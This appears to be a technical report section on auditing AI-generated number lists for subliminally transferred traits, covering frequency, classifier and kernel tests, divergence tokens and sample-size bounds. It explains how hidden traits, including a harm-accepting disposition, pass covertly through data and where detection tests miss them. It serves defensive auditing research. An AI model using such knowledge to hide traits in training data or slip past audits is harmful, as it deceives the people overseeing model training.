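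However, the teachers in this comparison averaged only 1.0 to 1.2 numbers per answer, because fine-tuning on one-word answers had taught them to stop early. The original lists therefore had almost no order for resampling to destroy, and the resampled lists, with about ten numbers each, gave the student many more draws from the same frequencies. When the researchers cut the resampled lists for dogs to a single number, the lists retained 29% of the transfer instead of 62%. For twelve teachers that wrote longer answers, the full resampled lists retained only 11% on average.

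The teachers' short answers would also have made an audit misleading. The untuned model wrote about 13 numbers before reaching its length limit, so counting the numbers per answer would have been enough to flag these teachers. But the difference came from the format of the fine-tuning examples, not from their preference for dogs, and a control fine-tuned in the same format should show it too.

In OLMo-1B, a larger base model from the Allen Institute for AI, resampled lists retained much less of a preference for elephants: 5%, 27%, 28% and 36% in four versions of the model. The strong OLMo teachers mostly wrote one number per answer. A single number has no order, so the missing signal probably lay in how the number depended on the request. The two experiments used different traits and training settings, so the model family may not have caused the gap.

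Frequency tests look less promising for instruction-tuned models, which the standard experiment uses. Tang and colleagues cite earlier work on GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma in which shuffling a teacher's numbers across all its answers removed most of the transfer. Shuffling doesn't change how often each number appears, so a frequency test would give the same result for the original file and the shuffled one, even though the shuffled file has lost most of its effect.

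The results for chat models and Pythia partly agree. Chat models usually write up to ten numbers per answer, and frequencies also carried little of the signal in Pythia when the teachers wrote longer answers. But the share retained varied between stages of Pythia's training. For the same twelve teacher recipes, it was 47% and 54% at two earlier stages, even though answers at the second of these stages were longer than at the end of training. An auditor therefore can't predict from list length alone how much of a signal the frequencies will hold.

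At those two earlier stages, frequencies from the first number in each answer also retained more transfer than frequencies from all positions (41% against 32%, and 46% against 22%). It is therefore worth counting first numbers separately, which also avoids dependence between numbers in the same list. Adding nine ordinary numbers from the base model after one resampled number reduced transfer compared with using the resampled number alone.

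### Similar traits, similar numbers

If a frequency test does find a difference, similar traits may have left similar marks. Zhao and Zhong examined this in Qwen2.5-7B with 30 colours, 30 cities, 30 animals and 30 trees. For each trait and request, they calculated how the instruction changed the probability of every number from 00 to 99 as the first number of the answer:

shift(*n*) = log [*p*(*n* with the trait) / *p*(*n* without it)]

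They subtracted the average shift across all 30 traits, gave more weight to numbers the model writes often, and measured how similar the patterns were for each pair of traits. They then checked whether this similarity predicted transfer between traits, which is how much a student trained on one teacher's lists came to favour each of the 30 answers. For comparison, they tried two measures based on entangled numbers. The table gives the correlations for students trained on ordinary number lists.

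| Measure | Colours | Cities | Animals | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of shifts across all numbers | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Information in the ten most entangled numbers | −0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 | −0.13 |
| All shifts, weighted by entanglement | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The full pattern of shifts was clearly more informative than the ten most entangled numbers. The comparison may somewhat understate how informative entanglement is, because Qwen needs two tokens for a two-digit number. The entanglement measures did better when the researchers replaced the numbers with single-token symbols, but they were still less informative than the full pattern.

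For colours, both the patterns and the transfer of traits roughly followed families of hues. In all 30 of the study's conditions, which also covered other models and kinds of data, traits transferred more strongly within a group of similar traits than between groups. In 508 of 900 cases, another trait in the same group gained more than the teacher's own trait. For example, a student trained on lists from a teacher that loved vermilion became about 17% more likely to answer "vermilion", while its probability of answering "red", initially very low, rose more than 50,000-fold.

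An auditor who matches a file to a red teacher should therefore report a probable preference for reddish colours, not red specifically. Even this inference is indirect, because Zhao and Zhong compared shifts request by request. Overall frequencies combine all requests, so opposite shifts can cancel out.

The numbers may not show whether the teacher likes or dislikes its subject, either. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students named crimson as their favourite colour 65% of the time when their teachers loved it and 3% of the time when their teachers hated it. But even the students whose teachers hated crimson gave the word "crimson" a higher probability than the base model did. This fits Kim and Choi's finding that number patterns depended more on the animal than on the teacher's attitude to it.

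Hadley and Gultepe argue instead that the relationship between a prompt and its numbers is close to random, so prompts for similar traits, such as those about tigers and lions, need not produce similar datasets. Their main evidence is that adding random noise to the weights shared by teacher and student made transfer stronger, by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma 2B and 1.3 in Llama 3.1 8B. They would expect noise to weaken transfer if it relied on meaningful links, such as the one between cats and nine lives.

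The noise experiment supports the idea that the links between traits and numbers are arbitrary, but it did not test whether tiger and lion prompts produce similar lists. If a model represents tigers and lions in nearly the same way, both prompts can push its numbers in nearly the same direction, even if that direction is arbitrary. Zhao and Zhong's results favour this explanation. When they replaced numbers with randomly chosen tokens, the pattern of transfer between groups stayed much the same, with correlations of 0.76 for cities, 0.96 for animals and 0.77 for colours. But the correlations for number lists are modest outside colours, so an auditor can't assume that every pair of similar traits will produce similar lists.

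### When to rely on frequencies

Comparing frequencies is most useful when the auditor has matched control data and reference lists from teachers with candidate traits. The auditor should count whole numbers for Llama and digits at each position for Qwen, because those are the units in which each model chooses its numbers. Testing a few numbers chosen in advance makes sense only if their link with the trait holds in the model that wrote the file.

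Comparing overall frequencies can miss a trait that changes how a teacher's answers depend on the request. Suppose the reference model opens 1.0% of its answers with 43. An owl-loving teacher does so in 1.2% of answers when the first starting number is even and in 0.8% when it is odd. If half the starting numbers are even, 43 opens 1.0% of both models' answers overall, and collecting more data will not reveal the trait in that total. A student is trained on each answer together with its request, so it can still learn the difference.

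If the file includes the requests, the auditor can count the answers to even and odd starting numbers separately. But the auditor has to think of this split first, and an answer could depend on its request or on the numbers before it in countless other ways.

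## Testing order and context with classifiers and kernel tests

An auditor can use two general tests without listing every way the numbers might depend on each other or on the request. A classifier two-sample test trains a program to tell suspect lists from control lists. A kernel test checks whether lists resemble others from their own file more than they resemble lists from the other file. Either test can detect effects of order and context, but only if its input includes information about them. Experiments with chat models suggest that much of a trait's signal is in the order and context of the numbers.

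### What shuffling removes

Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers within a teacher's answers before training a student on them. According to Hadley and Gultepe, this destroyed the signal, although the number frequencies stayed the same.

Shuffling removes both the order of neighbouring numbers and any link between a number and its position in the answer. If a teacher produces 43 unusually often only at the start of its answers, shuffling spreads the extra 43s over all positions. The more drastic shuffle described earlier, which moves numbers between answers, also separates them from the requests that prompted them.

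| Change to the lists | Overall frequencies | Order within a list | Link between answer and request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle numbers within each list | Kept | Lost | Partly kept |
| Shuffle numbers across all lists | Kept | Lost | Lost |
| Give each whole answer to another request | Kept | Kept | Lost |

The third change would isolate the role of the request. Tang and colleagues ran a similar test with Pythia-160M. They trained two students on the lists from each of 102 teachers that preferred dogs. One student saw the full requests, and the other saw them with the starting numbers deleted. After ten passes through the data, the probability of "dog" was on average 28.1 percentage points above the control with the full requests and 13.4 points above it with the shortened ones. Both students saw the same answers, and the deleted numbers were random, so those numbers carried no trait themselves.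 The students evidently learned more from the teacher's numbers when they saw them in their original context.

An auditor should therefore keep the requests with the answers. A supplier who delivers only the answers removes information that both a student and a test could use.

### Divergence tokens

Schrodi and colleagues tested the role of divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* reports that transfer mostly disappeared when they left these tokens out of the loss. Students that learned only from divergence tokens still acquired the trait, according to *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026).

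Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, looked for divergence tokens in ordinary prose. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B into two teacher models, one more likely than the other to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal, and had both answer science questions. At every position in an answer, they gave both teachers the same preceding text and recorded each one's most likely next token. They counted the written token as a divergence token if it was the most likely one for the teacher that wrote the answer but not for the other teacher. About 2% of positions had a divergence token.

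They then trained students on each teacher's answers and measured how much more often the cautious teacher's student avoided harm.

| Positions left out of the loss | Gap between Qwen2.5-7B students, in points | Gap between Granite-4.1-8B students, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 23.5 |
| Random positions, same number | 27.1 | 26.1 |
| Divergence tokens | 19.6 | 9.5 |

Leaving out the divergence tokens cut the gap by 28% for Qwen and 64% for Granite, compared with leaving out random positions. A small share of tokens therefore accounted for much of the effect, though a substantial gap remained.

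Whether a token was a divergence token depended on its context. The word "how" was a divergence token in 35% of its occurrences in the harm-accepting teacher's answers, but never in the other teacher's. Counting every "how" would mix the informative occurrences with the others, and counting every 43 in a file of number lists can do the same.

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* measured the concentration differently, by comparing each token's log-probability under prompts about owls with its log-probability under neutral prompts, across 7,288 sequences from an owl-loving Qwen model. On average, the five tokens with the largest differences accounted for 67% of the total absolute difference in a sequence. Five tokens would be 10% of a 50-token sequence.

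To find divergence tokens, an auditor has to run the models on identical text. Two finished files contain very little of it, even if both models answered the same requests, because once the first new numbers differ, everything after them follows a different context. Only the first new number in each answer follows exactly the same text in both files, so it is the cleanest place to compare responses to a request.

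### The classifier two-sample test

A classifier can search for differences without the auditor specifying them. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the general method. For number lists, it works like this:

1. Take equal numbers of suspect and control lists, and label each list with its source.
2. Split the lists at random into two halves. If both models answered the same requests, keep the two answers to each request in the same half.
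3. Train a classifier on the first half to predict the labels.
4. Use it on the second half, and record the share of lists that it labels correctly.
5. Randomly reassign the labels in the second half, swapping them within each pair of answers to the same request, and calculate the accuracy again. Repeat this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of results at least as high as the original accuracy.

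The pairs in step 2 matter because a flexible classifier can memorise requests. If it has seen a request with the suspect model's answer in training, it may label the control model's answer to that request as suspect too. Such errors would push the accuracy below 50%, even if the classifier could otherwise detect a difference between the lists.

The auditor must not test the classifier on its own training data, because a flexible classifier can score highly there even if both halves of the data came from the same model. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) rejects such estimates as overoptimistic. Setting half the lists aside for testing reduces the test's power somewhat. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023), a review, describes an alternative that avoids the split by training on all the lists, then retraining from scratch on each random relabelling.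 The original classifier's score is inflated, but so are the scores it is compared with. This method requires 1,000 rounds of training.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab skip the permutations and use a formula. If the files come from the same distribution, each held-out list is a coin toss, so the accuracy varies around 0.5 with a standard error of 1/(2√*n*), where *n* is the number of held-out lists from both files together. If the classifier's true accuracy is 0.5 + ε, the approximate power at a threshold of 0.05 is

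power = Φ( (ε√*n* − 0.82) / √(0.25 − ε²) )

Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below *x*, and 0.82 is half of 1.645, the value that such a variable exceeds 5% of the time. A classifier that is right 52% of the time is almost useless on any one list, but it has a power of about 35% with 1,000 held-out lists and 99% with 10,000.

### Reading an AUC of 0.53

Van der Weijden and colleagues used logistic regression to classify their panda and control lists. This method multiplies each feature of a list by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. The classifier had an AUC of 0.53, so they concluded that the two sets were "not meaningfully separable".

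If the classifier's scores carry no information, the AUC measured on *n* held-out lists per class varies around 0.5 with a standard error of

√( (2*n* + 1) / (12*n*²) ) ≈ √( 1 / (6*n*) )

Whether an AUC of 0.53 is distinguishable from chance therefore depends on *n*. The last column of the table gives the power of a two-sided test at a threshold of 0.05 if the true AUC is 0.53.

| Held-out lists per class | Standard error | p-value for a measured AUC of 0.53 | Power if the true AUC is 0.53 |
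|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.46 | 11% |
| 500 | 0.018 | 0.10 | 38% |
| 1,450 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 80% |
| 5,000 | 0.006 | 0.0000002 | Over 99% |

The figure of 1,450 comes from the standard rule that 80% power requires a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the threshold plus 0.84 for the power). Setting 0.03 equal to 2.8 × √(1/(6*n*)) gives an *n* of about 1,450.

Van der Weijden and colleagues had 30,000 panda lists. If they held out even a tenth of these and as many control lists, an AUC of 0.53 would be about four standard errors above chance. Their conclusion is right for single lists. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.53 means that the best cut-off labels about 52% of lists correctly. But averaging the scores of many lists from one source reduces the noise. Under the same assumption, the AUC would be about 0.77 for sets of 100 lists and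 0.99 for sets of 1,000. The result for large sets is the relevant one for an auditor, who has a whole file to judge.

Even if a test can distinguish the suspect file, the result still has to exceed the noise floor, which the auditor can estimate by running the same test on files written under several other neutral prompts. The number of neutral prompts limits how small the p-value can be. If the suspect file has a higher AUC than all nine neutral files, the p-value is 1 in 10, because each of the ten files would be equally likely to rank highest if the suspect file were also neutral. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 neutral files.

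### What the classifier has to see

A logistic regression given only the count of each number in a list is a frequency test, because the counts contain no order. To test order and context, the auditor has to supply features that describe them.

| Features | What they can reveal |
|---|---|
| Each digit of each number | A preference for 8 as the second digit |
| Each number's position in the list | A number that is common only at the start of answers |
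| Steps between neighbours, shared last digits, repeats | Avoided repeats, or long rising series |
| Starting numbers, and how the answer relates to them | Copying, or continuing the pattern in the request |
| Combinations of the above | A number that is common only after certain starting numbers |

A logistic regression can miss a pattern that depends on two features together unless their combination is also a feature, and such combinations are easy to leave out. In the earlier example, an owl-loving teacher opened with 43 more often after an even starting number and less often after an odd one, but no more often overall than the reference model. If a logistic regression has only the features "opens with 43" and "the first starting number is even", each is equally common in both files, so the best weight for both is zero and the AUC stays at 0.5 however many lists there are. The regression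 needs a third feature that is 1 only if both of the others are true. Decision trees, which FLIPS used on coin tosses, and neural networks can learn such combinations without being given them as features.

Adding every possible combination as a feature doesn't work either. There are a million ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 999, but a file of 10,000 lists with ten new numbers each contains only 90,000 neighbouring pairs. Most pairs never occur, so a classifier would mainly learn chance patterns in its training half. Coarser features avoid this. For example, the last digit of one number and the first digit of the next form roughly 100 combinations, each of which would occur about 900 times on average. Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe a general trade-off between simple classifiers, which miss complicated patterns, and flexible ones, which need more training data and so leave fewer lists for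 the test.

A classifier can also succeed by picking up an irrelevant difference between the files. For example, a classifier given the length of each list would have recognised the Pythia teachers that stopped early, without learning anything about dogs. The auditor should match the files on length, separators and the filter, then check which features have the largest weights and which lists the classifier labels most confidently.

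Lopez-Paz and Oquab also use the test on a single dataset to check whether two quantities depend on each other, by training the classifier to tell real pairs from randomly mismatched ones. An auditor could do this with pairs of requests and answers. Even ordinary lists would fail this test of independence, because models tend to continue the pattern of the starting numbers in the request, so the auditor would need to compare how accurately a classifier recognises the real pairs in each file.

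If a classifier finds nothing, the auditor has learned only that this classifier, with these features and this much data, could not separate the files. Planting a known signal helps show how strong a signal must be for the test to detect it. For example, the auditor can divide trait-free lists into two files, alter a small share of the lists in one of them so that a certain digit follows another more often, and run the same test. If the classifier detects the change only when it affects at least 5% of the lists, its null result on the suspect file doesn't rule out a similar pattern in 1% of them. Lists from a teacher whose trait is known to transfer make a more realistic check, since the auditor doesn't have to guess what the signal looks like.

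### Maximum mean discrepancy

Kernel tests need no training. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two items are, and maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares the average scores within and between two files:

MMD = (average within the suspect file) + (average within the control file) − 2 × (average between the files)

The averages within a file exclude comparisons of a list with itself. If both files come from the same distribution, lists from different files are on average about as similar as lists from the same file, so the result is close to zero.

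Gao and colleagues introduced this test for language models in 2024 and called it model equality testing. Their main kernel counts the positions at which two answers have the same token, and is zero if the answers are to different requests. It is related to the Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two strings differ.

Suppose two models each answer one request twice, with three numbers per answer. The suspect model writes 43, 71, 19 and 43, 58, 19, which match in two positions. The control model writes 12, 71, 26 and 12, 58, 30, which match in one. Of the four comparisons between the models, two have one match and two have none, so the average is 0.5 matches. The MMD is 2 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 2.

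The p-value can come from a permutation test that reassigns answers within each request. If the reference model is available, the auditor can instead draw pairs of fresh samples from it and calculate the MMD of each pair, which shows how large the MMD gets by chance. Gao and colleagues mostly used the second method, with 1,000 simulations, because permutation can reduce power somewhat.

The choice of kernel determines which differences the test can detect. *AgentProv* (2026), which uses MMD to check which tools a model chooses, points out that with a kernel that only registers exact matches, the MMD is the squared distance between two frequency tables. The same algebra applies to the Hamming kernel at each position:

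MMD = sum over positions and tokens of (share in suspect answers − share in control answers)²

For each request, the Hamming test therefore compares how often each token occurs at each position. It can detect a change in these frequencies, but not a change in how neighbouring tokens depend on each other. Suppose one model answers a request with 12, 12 half the time and 57, 57 the other half, while another answers with 12, 57 or 57, 12 equally often. The two models never give the same answer, but both numbers are equally common at both positions in both files, so the true MMD is zero.

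A kernel that counts matching pairs of neighbours would separate these files. Gao and colleagues also tried a kernel that counts all the substrings two answers share, which can in principle detect any difference but takes much longer to compute. Another kernel scores 1 only if two answers are identical. It can also detect any difference in principle, but it has little power because long answers are hardly ever identical. An auditor of number lists could use the Hamming kernel and a neighbour kernel together, with half the usual significance threshold for each.

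### Detecting changed models from their outputs

Gao and colleagues measured the power of their test on five Llama and Mistral models. They prompted the models to continue 25 Wikipedia excerpts by up to 50 tokens, and compared the original models with compressed and watermarked versions. With an average of ten answers per request and a threshold of 0.05, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4%. It needed fewer samples than the other kernels and than two standard tests on counts of whole answers, one a version of the chi-square test. Its power was much lower against 16-bit versions of the models, the mildest compression they tried.

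The fine-tuning results are closer to the problem of hidden traits, because training on one subject measurably altered a model's writing on another. Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples of code or Wikipedia text, then tested its continuations of Wikipedia text. Even after one pass through the code examples, the test detected the change more than half the time. These were long passages of prose, so the detection rates don't carry over to number lists.

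When they audited commercial services, they compared each one with both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights, since either could be a legitimate version of the model, and flagged it only if both tests rejected. An auditor of number lists can likewise compare a file with lists written under several neutral system prompts and flag it only if every test rejects. As with the thresholds in *API-TAIL*, this limits false alarms only if the neutral prompt actually used is among those tested.

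The standard subliminal-learning dataset doesn't suit this test well. Gao and colleagues had several answers to each request, but nearly every list in the standard dataset answers a different request, which leaves almost nothing to compare when averaging within a file. The auditor could group similar requests, for instance by the last digit of the last starting number, or ignore the requests, which turns the Hamming test into a comparison of frequencies at each position.

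The rank-based uniformity test, mentioned earlier for its trouble with 8-bit models, needs only one answer per request from the suspect model. As *DiFR* (2025) describes it, the auditor draws about 100 answers to the same request from a reference model, then ranks the suspect model's answer among them by the probability the reference model gives each one. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely. The test fits the layout of the standard dataset, but the auditor must be able to run the reference model and read its probabilities.

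Other recent methods save effort by choosing which requests to send. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) sends the same short prompt repeatedly and compares the log-probabilities of a single output token, because most changes to a model shift them at least slightly. Many services don't reveal these values, so *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses only the output. It looks for border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens tie as the most likely next token. At a temperature near zero, a model almost always gives the same answer to an ordinary prompt, but it alternates between the tied tokens on a border input. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie and stops the alternation.

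To find border inputs, they send each random prompt three times at the lowest temperature and keep the prompts that get more than one answer. They report that the resulting test costs a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method that uses only outputs, and they ran it on 131 services.

Divergence tokens may work in a similar way, since a weak trait can most easily change a model's first choice where two tokens are nearly tied. An auditor who can still query the suspected teacher could look for number requests that are border inputs for the reference model and see whether the teacher responds differently. An auditor with only a finished file can't choose the requests, and at a temperature of 1.0 the token probabilities change only gradually, even at a perfect tie. The border-input test also detects any change to the model, so a new system prompt could trigger it whether the prompt is neutral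 or about owls.

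## How much data a test needs

An auditor usually can't add data to a finished file, so it helps to work out beforehand which differences a file of that size could reveal. Even a well-chosen test can have almost no power if the counts vary more by chance than the trait shifts them.

### One number in a thousand

Suppose the reference model writes 43 with probability 0.001, and an owl-loving teacher writes it 20% more often, with probability 0.0012. In 100,000 numbers from each model, 43 will appear about 100 times in the reference model's output and 120 times in the teacher's. But even if the two probabilities were equal, chance would produce a gap of 20 or more about one time in six.

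The number of independent numbers needed in each file is

*n* = (*z*<sub>threshold</sub> + *z*<sub>power</sub>)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

For a threshold of 0.05 and 80% power, the two *z* values are 1.96 and 0.84, as in the earlier AUC calculation, so *n* is about 430,000. With that *n*, the counts would be about 430 and 516, a gap of 2.8 standard errors.

This assumes that the auditor chose 43 before looking at the data. An auditor who tests all 1,000 numbers at a threshold of 0.05 should expect about 50 false alarms if both files came from the same model. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.00005 here and keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. The first *z* value then rises to 4.06 and *n* to about 1.3 million.

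| | 43 named in advance | All 1,000 numbers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers needed per file for 80% power | 430,000 | 1.3 million |
| Power with 100,000 numbers per file | 27% | 0.3% |
| Smallest rise that 100,000 numbers per file would reveal with 80% power | 44% | 82% |

With the standard dataset, a search through all the numbers would find a single altered number only if that number had become at least about 80% more common.

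An auditor who can run the reference model can reduce these requirements by generating far more control data than there is suspect data, which removes nearly all the chance variation from the control data. The suspect file then needs about 210,000 numbers if the auditor names 43 in advance, or about 620,000 if not.

Pooling numbers whose frequencies shift together helps much more. In the earlier example of a slug-loving teacher, the share of numbers with 8 as the second digit rose from 10.2% to 11.0%. An auditor who tests that digit alone needs about 23,000 numbers per file. Testing all ten digits at all three positions, with a Bonferroni correction for 30 tests, takes about 47,000. An auditor who tested only one of the 100 numbers with 8 in the middle would need about 2.6 million.

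### One large change or many small ones

The Bonferroni correction works best when a trait greatly changes how often a few numbers appear. If the trait slightly changes how often many numbers appear, a single chi-square test on the whole table of counts is better. The next table compares the two approaches for 1,000 equally common numbers, again with 80% power and a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| What the trait changes | Total variation distance | Numbers per file, separate tests with Bonferroni | Numbers per file, one chi-square test |
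|---|---|---|---|
| One number becomes 20% more common | 0.0002 | 1.3 million | 6.4 million |
| Half the numbers become 3% more common, half 3% less | 0.015 | 2.7 million | 260,000 |

The chi-square test does badly in the first case because it adds the chance variation of 999 unchanged numbers to the one real difference. In the second case, it adds up a thousand differences that are too small to detect separately. An auditor who doesn't know which case applies can run both tests, each at half the usual threshold.

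The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the *i*-th one with *i* × 0.05/1,000, and flags every number up to the last one that passes. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged numbers, rather than the chance of having any. The procedure doesn't help if only one number has changed, because the smallest p-value still has to be below 0.00005. The tenth smallest, however, only has to be below 0.0005. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of traits that pass to a student model through the scores a judge model gives it, applied this correction to 46 tests of transfer and found transfer in 18.

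van der Weijden and colleagues made no correction across the animals, actors and politicians they tested. They explain that their claim is about whether traits transfer in general, with each trait serving as one replication. That is reasonable for a general claim, but the result for any single animal is weaker evidence than its confidence interval suggests.

Donoho and Kipnis (2020), in *Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables*, developed a test for cases between these extremes, where a small, unknown group of categories changes moderately. One of their examples is identifying an author who uses certain words slightly more often than other writers, when nobody knows in advance which words. They first calculate a p-value for each category by checking whether its occurrences are split evenly between the two files. They then compute

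HC = largest value of √*N* × (*i*/*N* − *p*<sub>(*i*)</sub>) / √( *p*<sub>(*i*)</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>(*i*)</sub>) )

Here *N* is the number of categories and *p*<sub>(*i*)</sub> is the *i*-th smallest p-value. The statistic measures whether there are more small p-values than chance would produce. With 1,000 categories, chance should put about 10 p-values below 0.01. If there are 25, the formula gives about 4.8 at that point, even if none would pass a Bonferroni correction. The auditor finds the threshold for the formula's largest value by simulating or shuffling trait-free data.

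Donoho and Kipnis proved that when there are many categories with high counts, this test can detect weaker shifts than the smallest p-value can, provided more than about *N*<sup>1/4</sup> of the *N* categories have changed. With 1,000 categories, that is about six. If fewer have changed, the two methods can detect equally weak shifts. The proof applies in the limit of ever larger tables, so six is only a rough guide for a real file.

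### Bounds that hold for any difference

All these calculations require the auditor to guess what the trait changed. Distribution testing, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies how much data is enough when the auditor knows only the minimum size of the change. The auditor chooses a total variation distance ε. The test must accept the two distributions with probability at least 2/3 if they are identical, and reject them with probability at least 2/3 if they are at least ε apart, however the difference is spread across the possible outcomes.

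One way to meet this standard is to estimate every probability and compare the estimates. This takes on the order of *k*/ε² samples for *k* possible outcomes, according to Canonne's *Topics and Techniques in Distribution Testing* (2024). But a test can detect that two distributions differ without estimating every probability, and this can take far fewer than *k* samples.

Paninski (2008), in *A coincidence-based test for uniformity given very sparsely-sampled discrete data*, proved that testing whether *k* outcomes are equally likely takes on the order of √*k*/ε² samples, where ε is the size of the unevenness to be detected, and that no test can always succeed with fewer. This is related to the birthday problem, in which a group of 23 people has an even chance of including two with the same birthday, although most days of the year are nobody's birthday. A sample of *n* outcomes contains about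 *n*²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/*k* if all outcomes are equally likely, and with a higher probability if they are not.

Suppose an auditor draws 10,000 samples from a source with a million possible outcomes, such as ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 999. If all outcomes are equally likely, there should be about 50 matches between draws. If the source uses only half the outcomes, there should be about 100, while chance typically moves the count by 7 to 10. The auditor can therefore easily detect the difference after seeing only about 1% of the possible outcomes.

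The same reasoning gives the general formula. At a distance of ε from uniform, the expected number of matches rises by at least 2*n*²ε²/*k*, and the standard deviation under uniformity is about *n*/√(2*k*). Their ratio is

excess / noise ≈ 2√2 × *n*ε² / √*k*

To keep this ratio at a fixed level, *n* has to grow in proportion to √*k*/ε².

Comparing two unknown sources is harder. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, proved that it takes on the order of

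max( *k*<sup>2/3</sup>/ε<sup>4/3</sup>, √*k*/ε² )

samples from each. Their test uses a variant of the chi-square statistic:

*Z* = sum of [(*X* − *Y*)² − *X* − *Y*] / (*X* + *Y*)

*X* and *Y* are an outcome's counts in the two files. An outcome that occurs once in total adds 0. One that occurs twice in the same file adds 1, and one that occurs once in each file subtracts 1. If the sources are identical, these contributions cancel on average. Most ordered pairs in a number file occur once or never, so the rare repeats provide nearly all the evidence.

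The extra samples are needed because common outcomes also produce repeats. Chan and colleagues proved that this need is unavoidable. They constructed two distributions that share a set of fairly common outcomes but have completely different rare ones. With too few samples, nearly all the repeats come from the common outcomes, which don't differ between the two distributions.

The next table gives the bounds for a distance of 0.05, leaving out the constants that multiply them.

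| What the auditor counts | Possible outcomes | Known reference, √*k*/ε² | Two unknown sources | Estimating every probability, *k*/ε² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single numbers | 1,000 | 13,000 | 13,000 | 400,000 |
| Pairs of neighbours | 1 million | 400,000 | 540,000 | 400 million |
| Triples | 1 billion | 13 million | 54 million | 400 billion |

The standard dataset has at most 100,000 single numbers, 90,000 neighbouring pairs and 80,000 triples. That is enough single numbers, but about six times too few pairs and nearly 700 times too few triples. These ratios are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because constant factors also affect how much data a test needs. For example, if each of 1,000 equally common numbers became 10% more or less common (a distance of 0.05), an ordinary chi-square test would need about 23,000 numbers per file to detect the change with 80% power.

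The chosen distance affects the bound even more. In Kim and Choi's experiments, the absolute differences between Qwen's number lists and the control added up to 6 to 14 percentage points. If that total covers all three digit positions, the total variation distance averages only about 0.01 to 0.02 per position. At a distance of 0.02 for whole numbers, the bound rises from 13,000 to about 79,000, close to the size of the standard dataset.

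### How structure and tolerance change the bounds

These bounds are worst cases. *A Survey on Distribution Testing* (Canonne, 2020) describes cases where knowing more about the distributions reduces the number of samples needed. If the reference is known exactly, that number depends on the reference's shape and is highest for a uniform reference. Checking a file against a binomial distribution, which puts most of its probability near the middle, takes on the order of *k*<sup>1/4</sup>/ε² samples. With 1,000 outcomes and a distance of 0.05, that is about 2,200 samples, compared with 13,000 for a uniform reference. Language models also concentrate probability on certain numbers, so an auditor who knows the reference model's probabilities may need less data than the uniform case suggests.

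An auditor can also reduce the data a test needs by grouping outcomes, for instance by counting last digits instead of whole numbers. Grouping never increases the total variation distance, but it may reduce it. For example, a rise in 43 and an equal fall in 53 cancel out when the auditor counts only last digits. Going from 1,000 numbers to 10 digits cuts √*k* by a factor of 10, so by the √*k*/ε² bound, the test needs less data if the distance shrinks by a factor of less than √10, or about 3.2.

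Accounting for a noise floor has the opposite effect. The bounds assume that two trait-free sources are identical, but neutral system prompts already produce slightly different numbers. An auditor who wants to accept any difference up to ε₁ and reject any difference above ε₂ faces what computer scientists call tolerant testing. Canonne's survey puts the cost of a general method on the order of

*k* / [(ε₂ − ε₁)² log *k*]

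A test on single numbers needs more than 100,000 samples when the noise floor is 0.02 and the trait causes a distance of 0.05. With a noise floor, one strange-looking count is not enough to reject a file, because the auditor has to measure how far apart the distributions are.

Chan and colleagues avoided the need for this extra data by measuring the difference as the sum of squared gaps between probabilities instead of total variation distance. With this measure, the amount of data needed to detect a difference is also enough to tell a small difference from one twice as large. This favours the kernel tests described earlier, some of which compute such a sum. However, squaring gives little weight to small changes spread over many rare numbers.

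An error probability of 1/3 is too high for an audit, but lowering it to 1/100 only roughly doubles the data needed to compare single numbers, according to the formula in *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability* (2020). Repeating a basic test on separate batches and taking a majority vote would require much more data.

### Numbers in the same list

All these calculations assume independent numbers. But if a model starts a list with large numbers and stays with them, the tenth number adds little information about how much the model favours large numbers in general. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of clustering with the formula

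effective sample = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

Here *m* is the number of values in each list, and ρ is the correlation between two values from the same list, measured on the feature the auditor is counting. With ten numbers per list and a ρ of 0.1, the denominator is 1.9, so 100,000 numbers carry as much information as about 53,000 independent ones. The first example would then need 2.5 million numbers instead of 1.3 million.

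Even a weak correlation within groups can greatly reduce the effective sample size when the groups are large. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages bias language models' judgements, had 8,387 observations on 63 items, or about 133 per item. The correlation within items was only 0.066, but it reduced the effective sample size to about 870.

Ignoring positive dependence also causes false alarms. With a denominator of 1.9, the true standard error is √1.9, or about 1.4, times the assumed one. A test designed to have a 5% false-alarm rate then has a rate of about 15%. The proportional increase is larger with a Bonferroni correction, which relies on the extreme tails. If every number had this much dependence, testing all 1,000 with the correction would produce about three false alarms on average instead of 0.05.

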